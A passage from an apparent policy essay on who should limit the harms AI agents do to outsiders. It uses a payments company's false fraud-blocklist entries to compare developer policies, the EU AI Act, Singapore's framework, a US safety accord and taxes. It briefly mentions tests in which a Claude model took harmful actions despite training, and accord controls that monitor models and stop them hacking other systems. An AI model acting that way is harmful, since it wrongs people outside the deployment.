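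The payments company has a fair reason to keep the exact threshold for its fraud checks secret, because thieves could use it to avoid detection, but it can still consult tenants' groups and people who have had false markers removed. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues suggest that banks may need structured input from affected people or their representatives when they write rules for their agents, depending on what the agents do. They also propose limits on aggregate measures, such as the gap between two groups' approval rates, which estimates for single actions would miss.

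An assessment usually rates a risk as low, medium or high, so the company would need to convert "high" into a figure, such as $2,000, for a policy engine to use. It could start from compensation awards, like the £500 and £200 that the Financial Ombudsman Service ordered in the two earlier cases. But awards reflect only complaints that succeed, and they may not cover everything the victim lost. Interviewing a random sample of people whose entries turned out to be false would give a better estimate.

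A firm also does not have to use the assessment in its runtime policies. The payments company could rate false listings as a high risk, file the document and leave its threshold at 17 per cent. A regulator could require the firm to name the runtime policy that addresses each serious harm in the assessment, or to explain in writing why it has none.

### Limits set by developers

A developer can restrict deployers through the contract they accept and through the way it trains the model.

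OpenAI's usage policies forbid customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as credit, insurance and employment without human review. Anthropic's policy requires a qualified professional to review model output in some similar areas, but the company clarified in 2025 that this applies to output that reaches consumers, not to dealings between businesses. A blocklist entry that one business shares with others could therefore fall outside the requirement, even though it is about a consumer.

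A developer can close the account of a deployer that breaks these rules, but only if it notices the violation. It might see the text that passes through its model, but that text would not necessarily show that a tenant had moved in after the thief moved out.

Developers also publish the rules they train their models to follow. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, compares its Claude models to a contractor who builds what clients want without violating "the safety codes that protect others". It tells Claude to consider how severe and reversible a harm would be, how many people it would affect and whether they had consented. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, sets a goal of preventing "serious harm to users or others".

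This kind of training could protect people whom a deployer has overlooked. A model that came across the date of the woman's lease might decide not to list her, even though no runtime policy required it to check. But the tests of Claude Mythos 5 showed that training makes harmful actions less likely without ruling them out, so a deployer still needs a policy engine.

Both documents also acknowledge the developer's own commercial interests. The Model Spec includes the goal of protecting OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm". The constitution calls Claude "central to Anthropic's commercial success" and tells it to weigh legal, financial and reputational damage to Anthropic, though it gives the company's interests no special weight beyond that.

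A developer's interests can help outsiders, since it may fear a scandal at any of its thousands of deployers. But it will worry most about harm that people would trace to its model, and few people would trace a false blocklist entry back to the model. A developer that refused too many profitable tasks would also lose business to competitors, or to models that deployers can download and run without its supervision.

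### European rules

Governments can impose duties on a deployer whatever model it uses. The EU AI Act does this most fully. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Act covers both deployers and developers (which it calls "providers"). But most of its rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed them just before the main ones were due to start.

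Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates. Rules for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services start on 2 December 2027. Rules for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws start on 2 August 2028. National Law Review lists credit assessment among the postponed uses.

Once the rules apply, a deployer of a high-risk system must follow the developer's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also tell people when it uses the system to make or help make decisions about them, and they can ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them. The woman on the blocklist needed both, but the payments company would probably not have to give her either, because the Act leaves fraud detection out of its credit-scoring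 category.

The Act's ban on "nudification" is already in force and a good example of a fixed prohibition that protects third parties. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that it covers AI systems that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". The consent must come from the person pictured, who may never have used the service. The ban applies to both selling and using such a system, so it binds developers and deployers. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

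*EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that developers that sell image generators in the EU must also build in adequate safeguards, such as tools that detect abuse. Enforcement will be harder. *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) found that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites remained accessible in the EU just after the ban began. It is too early to judge what the fines will achieve, but an anonymous website has much less to fear from them than a company like X, which has staff and revenue in Europe.

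### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore has written guidance for firms that deploy agents. Compliance is voluntary, but firms remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

Parts of the framework reflect the deployer's point of view. IMDA's diagram of the organisations and people involved runs from model developers to end users and leaves out people who don't use an agent but are affected by it. The framework recommends human approval for actions that "may trigger liability" and leaves each organisation to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. According to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the government developed the framework with feedback from public agencies and private organisations. The May 2026 revision drew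 on comments from more than 60 companies.

Other parts of IMDA's guidance would protect outsiders. It warns of agents that make unfair hiring decisions or overwhelm external systems with requests. It also recommends that a person approve irreversible actions, such as sending communications, whether or not they could lead to a lawsuit. To keep approval from becoming automatic, it advises firms to monitor how quickly reviewers respond and how often they overrule the agent. A payments company that followed this advice would probably have an employee examine each blocklist entry and would notice if that employee approved 100 entries in ten minutes.

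### American commitments and reporting demands

The main federal measures in the United States so far are voluntary and concern developers. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of oversight:

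- controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, and that prevent it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The companies have since agreed to hire the external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). No date has been set for the auditors to finish.

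The accord creates no new legal requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its message to the companies as "police yourselves". Like Gujarat's factories before the reform, the companies hire their own auditors. The accord would help outsiders such as Hugging Face because it covers models that break into other people's systems, but it places no duty on a payments company that builds an agent on one of those models.

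In October 2026, the White House told AI companies to report incidents like the false police tip, and the leaders of its AI task force warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force plans a system for AI labs to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and similar problems, but discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

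Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has gone further by requiring developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a developer would not have to report a false blocklist entry, even one it knew about.

The table shows whom each of these measures binds.

| Measure | Legal force | Who must follow it | Does it cover the blocklist entry? |
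|---|---|---|---|
| Data-protection impact assessment | Law in the EU and Britain | Deployers that use personal data | Probably, but it sets no threshold |
| EU high-risk rules | Law, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Developers and deployers | Probably not |
| EU nudification ban | Law since 2 December 2026 | Developers and deployers | No |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | Deployers | Yes, through human approval |
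| White House accord | Voluntary | Six companies that signed it | No |
| White House reporting demand | No formal rule yet | AI companies, mainly developers | No |
| California's SB 53 | Law since January 2026 | Developers of the most powerful models | No |

### Taxing the harm

A government could tax the harm and let firms decide how to reduce it, as Pigou proposed for railway sparks. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) argues that taxes could discourage harmful uses of AI, compensate the people who bear the costs, and pay for regulators. Governments already collect taxes and audit taxpayers, so they would not need to build a new oversight system first. In the United States, Congress can also pass major tax bills with a simple majority, which makes them easier to enact than most regulations.

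A tax works best when someone can measure the harm or something closely tied to it. Virginia has approved a tax on the electricity that data centres use. Utilities already meter that electricity, but nobody keeps a similar measure of false accusations. Faivre and Cen say that harms to people's rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, may be unsuitable for taxation altogether.

The blocklist shows why. A government that could not tell which entries were false might tax every entry. With one false entry in five, the average harm is $400 per entry. But the company saves only $200 by listing someone who is certainly a thief, so a $400 tax would stop it from listing anyone. A tax of about $178 would work much better, because the company would then list only people it was at least 91 per cent sure were thieves. To set that tax, the government would need to know how much a missed thief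 costs the company. If the cost were $1,000 instead of $200, the right tax would be about $653.

Taxing AI use in general would be less precise still. A tax on computing power would make a careful agent more expensive to run than a careless one, because checking when a tenant moved in takes extra steps. Faivre and Cen also warn that firms may pass a tax on to others or move their operations to places without one. The strongest argument for such a tax may be that its revenue could pay for independent audits of blocklist entries.

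### Objections to outside rules

Critics first object to the burden that outside rules impose. Strict policies make agents less useful, and Faivre and Cen note that rules written specifically for AI may force a small firm to hire compliance staff. This is a good argument against rules that produce documents nobody uses, but it is weaker against a precise check such as the tenancy check, which prevents about $100 of harm for every $5 it costs.

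Rules can also lag behind the technology. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and many of its main duties for high-risk systems will start more than three years later. Lawmakers delayed them so that standards and support would be ready, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. But governments sometimes act faster. The nudification ban took effect less than a year after Grok began producing sexualised images of real people, and Singapore revised its framework four months after launching it. A rule that limits results, such as the share of a firm's blocklist entries that are false, would need less updating than one that specifies a technical method.

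More seriously, regulators often know less than the firms they supervise. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) says that the small American government body that assesses new AI models has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Regulators also struggle to match private salaries.

Regulators can reduce this disadvantage by requiring firms to hand over evidence. An auditor could use a policy engine's logs to test what a stricter threshold would have blocked. The regulator would still have to pay someone to investigate a sample of cases, but this requires much less knowledge of how language models work.

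Finally, a rule that protects one group can take benefits away from another. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own proposal for banks. They would measure how often it stopped agents unnecessarily, how much delay it caused and how much business the bank lost. They say a bank should narrow or reject the design if it unacceptably harms the business or its customers.

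A regulator could test a blocklist rule in the same way before enforcing it. Suppose the payments company logged for a year which entries a 90 per cent threshold would have stopped, and found that it would have stopped 2,000 of 5,000, including 900 false ones. Enforcing the threshold would have saved innocent people $1.8 million. It would also have left 1,100 thieves off the list, at a cost to the company of $220,000. If each of those thieves went on to steal $800 from other firms, the total cost would be $1.1 million, less than the amount saved, and the rule would be worth having. If each stole $1,500, the total would be about $1.9 million, more than the amount saved, and the regulator should choose a lower threshold or require better evidence.
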